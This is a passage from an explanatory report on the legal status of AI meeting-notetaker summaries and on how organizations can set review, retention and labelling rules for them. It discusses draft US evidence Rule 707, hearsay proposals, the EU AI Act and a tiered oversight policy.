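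Many of the critics thought "machine-generated" was too broad, since it could cover emails, faxes and data copied from phones. They also found "simple scientific instruments" vague. Others wanted advance notice of AI evidence, or standards separate from those for experts.

A more fundamental objection was that a rule for AI evidence offered without an expert might encourage parties to do without experts. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that litigates for free-market causes, supported the rule's goals but argued that its text would probably bring more unreliable evidence into trials. Andrea Roth, a Berkeley law professor whose advice influenced the drafting, replied that "the status quo already allows this" in a comment letter quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Roth's argument is stronger, because a rule that adds a reliability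 test can't make admission easier than having no test. Still, lawyers who had never considered offering AI output without an expert might take the rule as an invitation to do so.

The American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* supports the rule because AI output often functions like expert testimony. The Justice Department prefers no rule. It told the committee that judges can already control such evidence, and that the problem of parties offering AI output without an expert had not yet appeared in court. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, said at the same meeting that defenders were already seeing it. She distinguished between software that copies a phone's contents, which may need no expert, and an AI tool that searches the copy for patterns or relationships.

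### The May 2026 redraft

At its meeting on May 7, 2026, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules considered three new versions. One required an expert to establish reliability before the judge, and another also required an expert at trial. Members preferred a middle version, which makes these changes to the August text:

- It covers "artificial intelligence" instead of machine-generated evidence, with a definition from a 2020 federal law, and drops the exemption for simple instruments.
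- It ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but lets the judge accept other proof in exceptional circumstances.
- It requires reasonable notice to the other side.
- It exempts facts that a judge can accept without proof, such as distances on Google Maps.

The accompanying note is more useful to a records manager than the rule. It tells judges to consider whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated it, what records it keeps and deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually find the method unproven, though validation studies showing a low error rate may be enough. The note also warns that a certificate authenticating computer output does not establish that the output is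 reliable.

The notetaker in the supplier's case would do badly under those criteria. The company deleted the recording, a rerun might give a different summary, and nobody can explain why the model wrote "approved". A company that had kept a full provenance entry and measured the notetaker's error rate could offer evidence on most of these points.

### The October conference and the stalled draft

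The committee didn't put the redraft out for comment. Members agreed unanimously to discuss it and a draft rule on deepfakes with technical experts and practicing lawyers in the fall. The wait adds to a federal rulemaking process that already takes years. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated in May that Rule 707 could not take effect for more than three years, but suggested that the delay might show whether the problem was big enough to need a rule.

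The committee scheduled its fall meeting for October 15, 2026, in Boston, according to PolicyRisk's *Judicial Committee Schedules Another Meeting on Evidence Rules*. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project. It cited the burden on litigators, the slowness of rulemaking compared with the technology, and the difficulty of defining AI. Mothballing would shelve the idea without rejecting it. The committee took a similar approach in May, when it planned to hold its deepfake rule in reserve in case the problem grew. The Standing Committee next meets on January 5, 2027, and courts have to use the existing rules in the meantime.

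Ontario's Civil Rules Committee, by contrast, is drafting rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) reported that the text was due in November.

### Whether Rule 707 would cover a meeting summary

Even if the committee revived Rule 707, it probably wouldn't apply to the supplier's summary. The rule would cover only evidence that would be expert testimony if a person gave it. According to Proskauer, the committee's example was an AI report in a malpractice case that concluded a doctor had missed a diagnosis. By contrast, a secretary who was at the meeting needs no expertise to testify that the manager approved a payment.

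The secretary heard the manager speak, but the notetaker processed audio with statistical methods that no ordinary witness could explain. The supplier's opponent could therefore argue that the notetaker's output is expert evidence, even though its subject is ordinary. That argument stretches the text of the draft, which compares the output with what a witness would say. The redraft may also not apply to the notetaker, because its definition of AI covers systems that make "predictions, recommendations or decisions", and a summary of a past meeting is not obviously any of these.

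Some other outputs of the same notetaker would be more likely to fall under the rule. The tool might rate the supplier's tone as 87% likely to indicate agreement, or infer from a year of calls who really controlled the budget, and a party would normally need an expert to give either opinion. The rule would then apply to an unusual feature of the notetaker but not to its most common output.

An unreviewed summary could therefore avoid every rule designed to test reliability. It isn't hearsay if only people can make statements, and it isn't expert evidence if anyone could have taken the notes. The judge could still exclude it under Rule 403, but that rule favors admission because the danger of misleading the jury must substantially outweigh the evidence's value.

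### Bellin's proposal to treat AI statements as hearsay

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, proposes expanding the definition of hearsay to include statements by AI, then using the existing exceptions to decide which ones to admit. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) includes the abstract of his article, forthcoming in the *Harvard Law Review*. He thinks existing rules can mostly handle experts who use AI and forgeries made with it, but he sees a gap for ordinary witnesses. No rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant committed the crime, although an officer generally couldn't repeat the same conclusion from a neighbor.

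The table applies this idea to the summary, assuming that the manager's own words are admissible.

| Evidence | Under the current rules | If AI statements count as hearsay |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier offers the summary that the analyst used for the budget | Probably admissible | Probably admissible, because the company acted on it |
| The supplier offers a summary that nobody at the company opened | Perhaps admissible as machine output | Probably inadmissible, unless the notetaker counts as the company's agent |
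| The company offers an unreviewed summary in its own favor | Perhaps admissible as machine output | Inadmissible under the business records exception, unless "someone with knowledge" can include software or the manager's speech is enough |
| The company offers a summary that an attendee checked and signed | Admissible if it meets the business records exception | The same |

These results are mostly sensible. The proposal would remove the advantage that unchecked output now has over a checked record, and it would make the company's use of a summary matter more than whether software wrote it. It wouldn't protect the company from the false "approved", because the hearsay rule has never protected parties from statements they adopted. The company would still have to persuade the jury that its own file was wrong.

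The hearsay exceptions would need some adaptation because they rest on ideas about people that don't apply to a language model, such as that someone has little time to invent a lie just after a shock. The most promising is Rule 807, the residual exception, which lets a judge admit hearsay that has sufficient guarantees of trustworthiness, after considering all the circumstances and any corroboration. The company could offer the error rate of its AI summaries and an email the manager sent the same afternoon. But Rule 807 also requires the evidence to be more useful on the point than anything else the party could reasonably obtain, and the supplier would reply that the company can call the manager to testify.

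Bellin's proposal also requires a definition of AI, and the difficulty of writing one has held up Rule 707. Too broad a definition would make every spell-checked email and automatic caption hearsay, and lawyers would have to find exceptions for evidence that nobody doubts.

Counting AI output as a statement would also require courts to decide whose statement it is. Rule 801(d)(2) covers statements by a party's agents, and a company that chooses a notetaker, sets its template and lets it email everyone on the call has given it much the same job as a secretary. If courts treated the notetaker as the company's agent, Waninger could use the Fireflies account against Marathon without showing that anyone there had read it, and the supplier could do the same with any summary in the company's files. Companies could then have to explain to a jury the fabrications their notetakers sent out.

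## Setting oversight requirements for an organization

Most organizations lack the time to check every AI summary against its recording, but checking none leaves errors like the supplier's $240,000 in the files. A practical policy is to check summaries more thoroughly when a false entry could cause more harm.

### Four levels of record

The table sets out a proposed policy for a company that runs an AI notetaker in most of its meetings.

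| Requirement | 1. Personal notes | 2. Circulated working summaries | 3. Decisions about money or people | 4. Statutory minutes and regulated records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | Nobody | The organizer reads the summary before it goes out | An attendee checks each decision, sum, date and condition against the recording | A trained minute-taker checks the whole text against the recording, then the board or responsible officer approves it |
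| How long to keep the source | 30 days at most | 60 days | Recording: until the check is done and any condition is settled. Transcript: as long as the record | Until the board or officer approves the text |
| What to log | Ordinary access log | Tool, date, first output and recipients | Full provenance entry | Full provenance entry, plus the approval |
| Label | "Personal AI notes" | "AI summary, unconfirmed" | "AI draft", with the reviewer's name and the entries checked | "Approved minutes", with a note that AI drafted them |
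| How many to sample | None | 60 a year | 299 a year | One in ten |
| Who answers for errors | The user | The organizer | The reviewer for the entries checked, the department head for whether checks happen | The company secretary or the responsible officer |

A law, a regulator or a legal hold can require longer retention at any level. For example, a broker may have to keep an emailed working summary for three years.

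Level 4 keeps the transcript for less time than level 3 because someone has already compared the whole text with the source and the people responsible have approved it. A level 3 reviewer checks only a few lines, so a later dispute may depend on one that nobody compared with the source. Directors also have good reason to want their unfinished thoughts deleted. Level 4 requires the full comparison and approval because the text may carry legal weight. In the UK, for example, the Companies Act 2006 requires companies to keep minutes of directors' meetings for at least ten years, and minutes that the chair has signed are evidence of what happened.

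White & Case recommends sorting meetings into categories, such as operational calls, strategy sessions and board meetings, and deciding which ones may use AI. Categories work well for deciding whether to switch the notetaker on, which a company has to do before the meeting, but less well for setting the level of review. The supplier's meeting would probably have counted as an operational call, and nobody could have been sure beforehand that a $240,000 payment would come up.

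The level should depend on what a summary contains and how people use it. A working summary moves up to level 3 when someone files it in a contract file or relies on it for a payment, and someone reviews it at that point. The contract system could enforce this by rejecting any AI summary without a reviewer's name. In the supplier's case, keeping the recording for 60 days would have been long enough, because the analyst used the summary in the sixth week, when the recording still existed. If the recording is gone, the summary keeps its "unconfirmed" label and nobody should pay a bill based on it alone.

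### What each requirement is for

Each requirement in the policy should help the company answer a question that an auditor or a court is likely to ask. The table also separates what the law requires of some organizations from what others have recommended and what is only proposed.

| Question | Law, for some organizations | Published guidance | Proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who compared this line with the recording? | EU users of high-risk AI, from December 2027, must assign competent people to oversee it | White & Case and Foley recommend human review | Which lines to check at each level |
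| Can we hear what the manager said? | Legal holds, federal retention schedules and rules for brokers | Australia's National Archives ties deletion of some transcripts to acceptance of the minutes | The 30 and 60 days, and tying deletion to the check |
| What did the software write, and what did people change? | California police must keep the first AI draft of a report | FINRA suggests considering logs of prompts, outputs and model versions | A provenance entry for every level 3 record |
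| Did the analyst know that nobody had confirmed this? | California police must disclose AI use in reports | White & Case suggests the label "AI-generated—subject to review" | Naming the entries that someone checked |
| How often is this tool wrong? | None specific to meeting summaries | The note to draft Rule 707 points judges to validation studies | The sample sizes |
| Who can explain this entry? | The same EU duty to assign overseers | Bara proposes a named owner for every AI output | Splitting responsibility between reviewer and department head |

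For an ordinary US company that no special rule covers, nearly all of this is voluntary until a lawsuit is foreseeable.

Foley recommends that the reviewer verify accuracy, remove informal comments, and match the organization's preferred tone. This guidance needs some care because people often state the conditions on a decision informally. A reviewer who follows the policy and deletes "let's see what legal thinks" has removed the most important words in the discussion. Keeping the AI's first output at least makes the deletion visible.

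Naming a responsible person also takes more than a job title. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that companies often offer an organization chart as proof of human oversight. It recommends evidence of who the reviewer is, what they may decide, what triggers an intervention and where problems go next. For a level 3 summary, the company could name the attendee who checks it, let that person block the filing, and refer to the legal team any disagreements about what the manager meant.

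### What the EU AI Act requires, and when

The detailed logging duties in the European Union's AI Act cover only "high-risk" systems, which include AI in certain regulated products and AI intended for listed uses such as hiring, managing workers and assessing people's credit. *Article 12* requires these systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their life. *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* requires providers to keep those logs for at least six months, and the European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for organizations that use the systems. Both retention duties cover only logs under the organization's control, and other laws can change the period.

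The duties for the listed uses were due to start in August 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation that took effect on July 27, postponed them to December 2, 2027, and set August 2, 2028, as the start date for AI in regulated products. One reason was that the technical standards were late. The standards bodies had missed two deadlines, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. Systems already in use when the duties start are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

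Most meeting summaries will fall outside these duties, whatever the date. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for comment in May, explain that classification depends on a system's intended purpose. Summarizing a negotiation with a supplier isn't on the list of high-risk uses. A notetaker sold to rate how employees behave in meetings would be, because the Commission counts "patterns of interaction with colleagues" as workplace behavior, and adding a human reviewer wouldn't change that classification.

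The draft exempts some tools that only assist, such as a writing assistant that improves the language of a promotion report after the manager has finished it, without changing the outcome. A tool that drafts the appraisal from a year of meeting transcripts would be hard to fit into that exemption, because there is no finished human assessment for it to improve. A company that uses AI summaries in personnel files should get legal advice on whether the exemption covers its tool.

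Even if the Act had covered the supplier's meeting, its minimum requirements would not have been enough. The lawsuit came in month nine, and a company could lawfully have deleted its logs after six months. Article 12 also describes what the logs are for, such as identifying risks, but sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, so a log could probably comply without containing the wording of any summary.

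Two other parts of the Act also cover AI that isn't high-risk. Organizations that use AI must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, though the 2026 amendments make clear that they don't have to guarantee any particular level. Half an hour of training on how AI notetakers leave out conditions would be a sensible start. Providers of tools that generate text must, with some exceptions, mark the output as AI-made in a form that software can read. Those that sold such tools before August 2026 had until December 2 to comply. Readers won't see that mark, so the organization's policy still needs to require a visible label.

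### ISO/IEC 42001 and the National Archives' advice

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a voluntary international standard for managing AI across an organization. Outside auditors can certify a company against it. It calls for an AI policy, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and regular management reviews, and its controls include logging events while an AI system is in use. It doesn't specify how long to keep a meeting recording or how many wrong summaries are too many, but the four levels could.

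A certificate would show an auditor that the company has a process for managing AI, which is useful, but it wouldn't show that any summary is accurate. It also doesn't create a legal presumption that a high-risk system complies with the AI Act. The European Parliament notes that harmonized European standards create that presumption, and only one had appeared by October 2026, on quality management for companies that provide AI systems.

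The US National Archives (NARA) recommends that agencies work with their lawyers, IT staff and others to adopt formal AI policies, but says no single approach suits every agency. *NARA 2025 AI Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (Shakir, 2025) describes guidance for NARA's own staff that requires human review of everything its approved AI assistant produces, along with continuous accuracy checks and a formal way to report incidents.

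A single rule for all summaries is easier to remember than four levels, and staff can't assign a summary to the wrong level. It suits an agency where staff use the assistant occasionally. At a company where a notetaker runs all day, staff would probably start approving summaries without reading them. The organization also has to update the policy as the systems that produce records change. RIMPA (2026), an Australian records managers' association, makes this point about Australian government agencies, 87% of which already use AI.

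### What the reviews would cost

Suppose a company produces 10,000 AI summaries a month, 5% of them (500) reach level 3 or 4, and each takes six minutes to review. Reviewing only those 500 would take 50 hours a month, while reviewing all 10,000 would take 1,000 hours.

Six minutes is enough to read a one-page summary and play a few short passages, but not to check statutory minutes in full. The next table assumes that 20 of the 500 need an hour each. It also includes the samples, allowing 50 minutes to play each recording.

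| Work | Number | Time each | Hours a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of level 3 | 480 a month | 6 minutes | 48 |
| Review of level 4 | 20 a month | 1 hour | 20 |
| Sample of level 2 | 60 a year | 50 minutes | 4 |
| Sample of level 3 | 299 a year | 50 minutes | 21 |
| Sample of level 4 | 24 a year | 50 minutes | 2 |
| Total | | | 95 |

The 50 hours don't include the organizers' time. If they spend two minutes reading each of 4,000 working summaries, that adds 133 hours, more than everything in the table combined. Many of them would have read the summary anyway, so the true extra time is lower, but a company that plans for only the 50 hours will underestimate the time needed.

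At the 2% error rate and 60% catch rate assumed earlier, 48 hours of checking at level 3 would catch about six errors a month, or one for every eight hours of work. That is worthwhile if a typical error at this level would take more than a day to trace and correct later. The error in the supplier example would have taken longer than that, even without a lawsuit. The 9,500 summaries at levels 1 and 2 would contain about 190 material errors a month before anyone read them. Many of these are tolerable under the policy because nobody is supposed to act on an unconfirmed summary, so the label and the move to level 3 are very important.

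### Whether to ban notetakers from sensitive meetings

Some advisers would avoid the problem by banning or restricting the tools. Amy Dufrane, who runs the human resources certification body HRCI, told the Associated Press, "I don't think companies should use it at all." Foley would bar notetakers from meetings with lawyers, HR investigations, internal audits and sensitive strategy discussions. White & Case is slightly less strict and would allow them in meetings with lawyers if the company has confirmed that the platform protects privilege.

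ABA Journal's *Use humans, not AI, to take meeting notes, attorneys say* reports the familiar worries about lost privilege and stray remarks. It quotes Doug Raymond, a corporate lawyer, who wants minutes to be accurate but also to have "the emphasis that the board would like". Minutes should record decisions rather than conversation, but an auditor may care most about the objection that the board would like to de-emphasize. Raymond's view therefore supports using human judgment in writing minutes more than it supports letting the board control that judgment.

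The New York City Bar Association took a more permissive view of recordings in Formal Opinion 2025-6, issued on December 22, 2025. It covers lawyers who use AI to record, transcribe or summarize conversations with clients. According to Ezel's *NYC Bar Formal Opinion 2025-6* (2025), a vendor's summary, lawyers must get the client's consent before recording and must check the AI's transcripts and summaries for accuracy themselves. ABA Journal adds that they should consider whether using the tool is prudent and advise clients about the disadvantages. MyShingle's *NYSBA Weighs In on AI Call Recording* (2025), which mistakenly credits the opinion to the state bar, notes that the consent rule is stricter than New York law, which generally lets one participant record without telling the others.

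The opinion is advisory and addressed to lawyers, but consent followed by a personal review is a reasonable model for other sensitive meetings. Even with consent, though, recording can make people less candid. 2Civility, a site on professionalism for Illinois lawyers, warns that lawyers who are being recorded may be less willing to admit weaknesses in a case, and that clients may hold back details their lawyers need.

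A ban prevents false AI summaries, but it removes the recording that could have proved what the manager said. It is also hard to enforce. ABC News notes that people can use personal notetaking devices that other participants can't see. An attendee could then have a recording when the company has none.

A ban is still the better choice in some meetings:

- The participants are getting legal advice, since a lost privilege may be impossible to restore.
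- Someone is reporting harassment or another serious complaint and may not speak freely on a recording.
- A participant whose consent the law requires has refused it.
- The meeting belongs at level 3 or 4, but nobody has time to review the summary.

For the last of these, a human should write short minutes and read the decisions aloud before people leave. This takes a minute and would also have worked in the supplier's case, because the manager would have heard "payment approved" and objected. A ban is usually a poor choice for contract negotiations without lawyers present, because people later dispute the exact words.

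Switching the notetaker off for part of a meeting is a useful compromise. A lawyer in the ABC News story insists on it before discussing anything substantive. The summary should then state when recording stopped, because readers may otherwise assume it covers the whole meeting.

### Staff who need the transcript

A total ban on AI notetakers can also exclude disabled employees. Deaf and hard-of-hearing employees may rely on live captions to follow meetings, and people with dyslexia, attention disorders or memory problems may need a transcript because they can't take notes while listening. In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act generally requires employers with 15 or more staff to make reasonable accommodations for disabled employees, unless that would cause undue hardship. A company that bans notetakers therefore needs a way to grant exceptions.

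The exception can often be narrow. The company doesn't have to save live captions. A human captioner can attend a privileged meeting under a confidentiality agreement that the company's lawyers have approved. If an employee needs a transcript afterwards, the company can give only that person access and delete the transcript on an agreed date.

Accuracy matters more for deaf employees, because they can't check a doubtful word by playing the recording. The policy should let them ask a colleague to listen to it, and shouldn't make a deaf employee the sole reviewer of a level 3 summary if checking it requires listening.

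### Three objections to the policy

The policy does create more material for an opponent to demand, as some lawyers would object, and a provenance entry that reads "rest not checked" could be awkward in front of a jury. But it adds long-lived material for only about 5% of summaries and sets short retention periods for most of the others, so it is compatible with much of the advice to keep less. Ignoring the policy is a greater legal danger. If the rules require a check before payment and nobody made one, the supplier's lawyers will show the jury the rule. A company should therefore adopt only the requirements it expects to meet.

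Another objection is that reviewers will sign without reading. Some will, and their signatures won't show who did. Requiring fewer reviews helps, since someone with three summaries to check has less reason to rush than someone with sixty. The company can also measure the problem by planting errors in copies of old summaries and counting how many the reviewers catch. It should tell staff that it runs such tests and keep the altered copies out of the files. Small tests give only a rough estimate. If reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%.

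Human minutes contain errors too, and the clinical comparisons don't show that humans always do better than AI. This is a reason to apply the same oversight levels to human minutes, because a false approval does the same harm whoever recorded it. The checks would differ slightly, because human minutes often have no recording to check them against. Attendees should therefore get the draft within a day, while they still remember the meeting, and correct it in writing.

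### Signs that the policy is failing

A company can collect every required signature even if its oversight policy doesn't work. Most of the useful warning signs are in data the company already has.

| What to measure | Warning sign | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Time from opening a one-page summary to approving it | Under a minute | The reviewer didn't read it |
| Playback during level 3 reviews | Reviewers sign without opening the recording | They are checking from memory |
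| Material corrections | None in 250 reviews | Reviewers are missing errors |
| Share of summaries at level 3 | It falls while the number of contracts doesn't | Staff are choosing a lower level to avoid the work |
| Recordings deleted before a level 3 review | Any | The deletion timer runs faster than the reviewers |
| "Unconfirmed" summaries cited for payments | Any | Staff are ignoring the label |
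| Who reports errors | Mostly customers, suppliers or auditors | Internal checks aren't working |

The one-minute threshold is based on reading speed. A 400-word page takes about 100 seconds to read at 240 words a minute, and a full minute even at 400 words a minute. A longer time is only weak evidence that the reviewer read the page, since they may have been doing something else.

At the error and catch rates used to calculate the costs, reviewers would correct 1.2% of summaries on average, so the chance of no corrections in 250 reviews is 0.988²⁵⁰, or about 5%. A long run without corrections could mean that reviewers are missing errors or that the notetaker has improved, so the company should check the sampled summaries before blaming anyone. If they contain errors that reviewers approved, the reviews are failing. If they don't, the notetaker may have improved and the company could review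 less.

These measures work best for teams, because staff who know they are being timed individually will learn to leave the window open to inflate their review time. The EU also gives a legal reason for care, since using AI to monitor and evaluate workers' performance is itself on the high-risk list, although counting corrections in a spreadsheet is not.

Someone needs the authority to act on the results. The National Archives' plan has a "hard stop": the agency halts any AI system that breaks its required risk practices until someone has fixed and revalidated it. A company could apply a smaller version to its notetaker. If the level 3 sample has too many errors, the tool can keep writing personal notes, but people write the entries for the contract file until a new sample passes.
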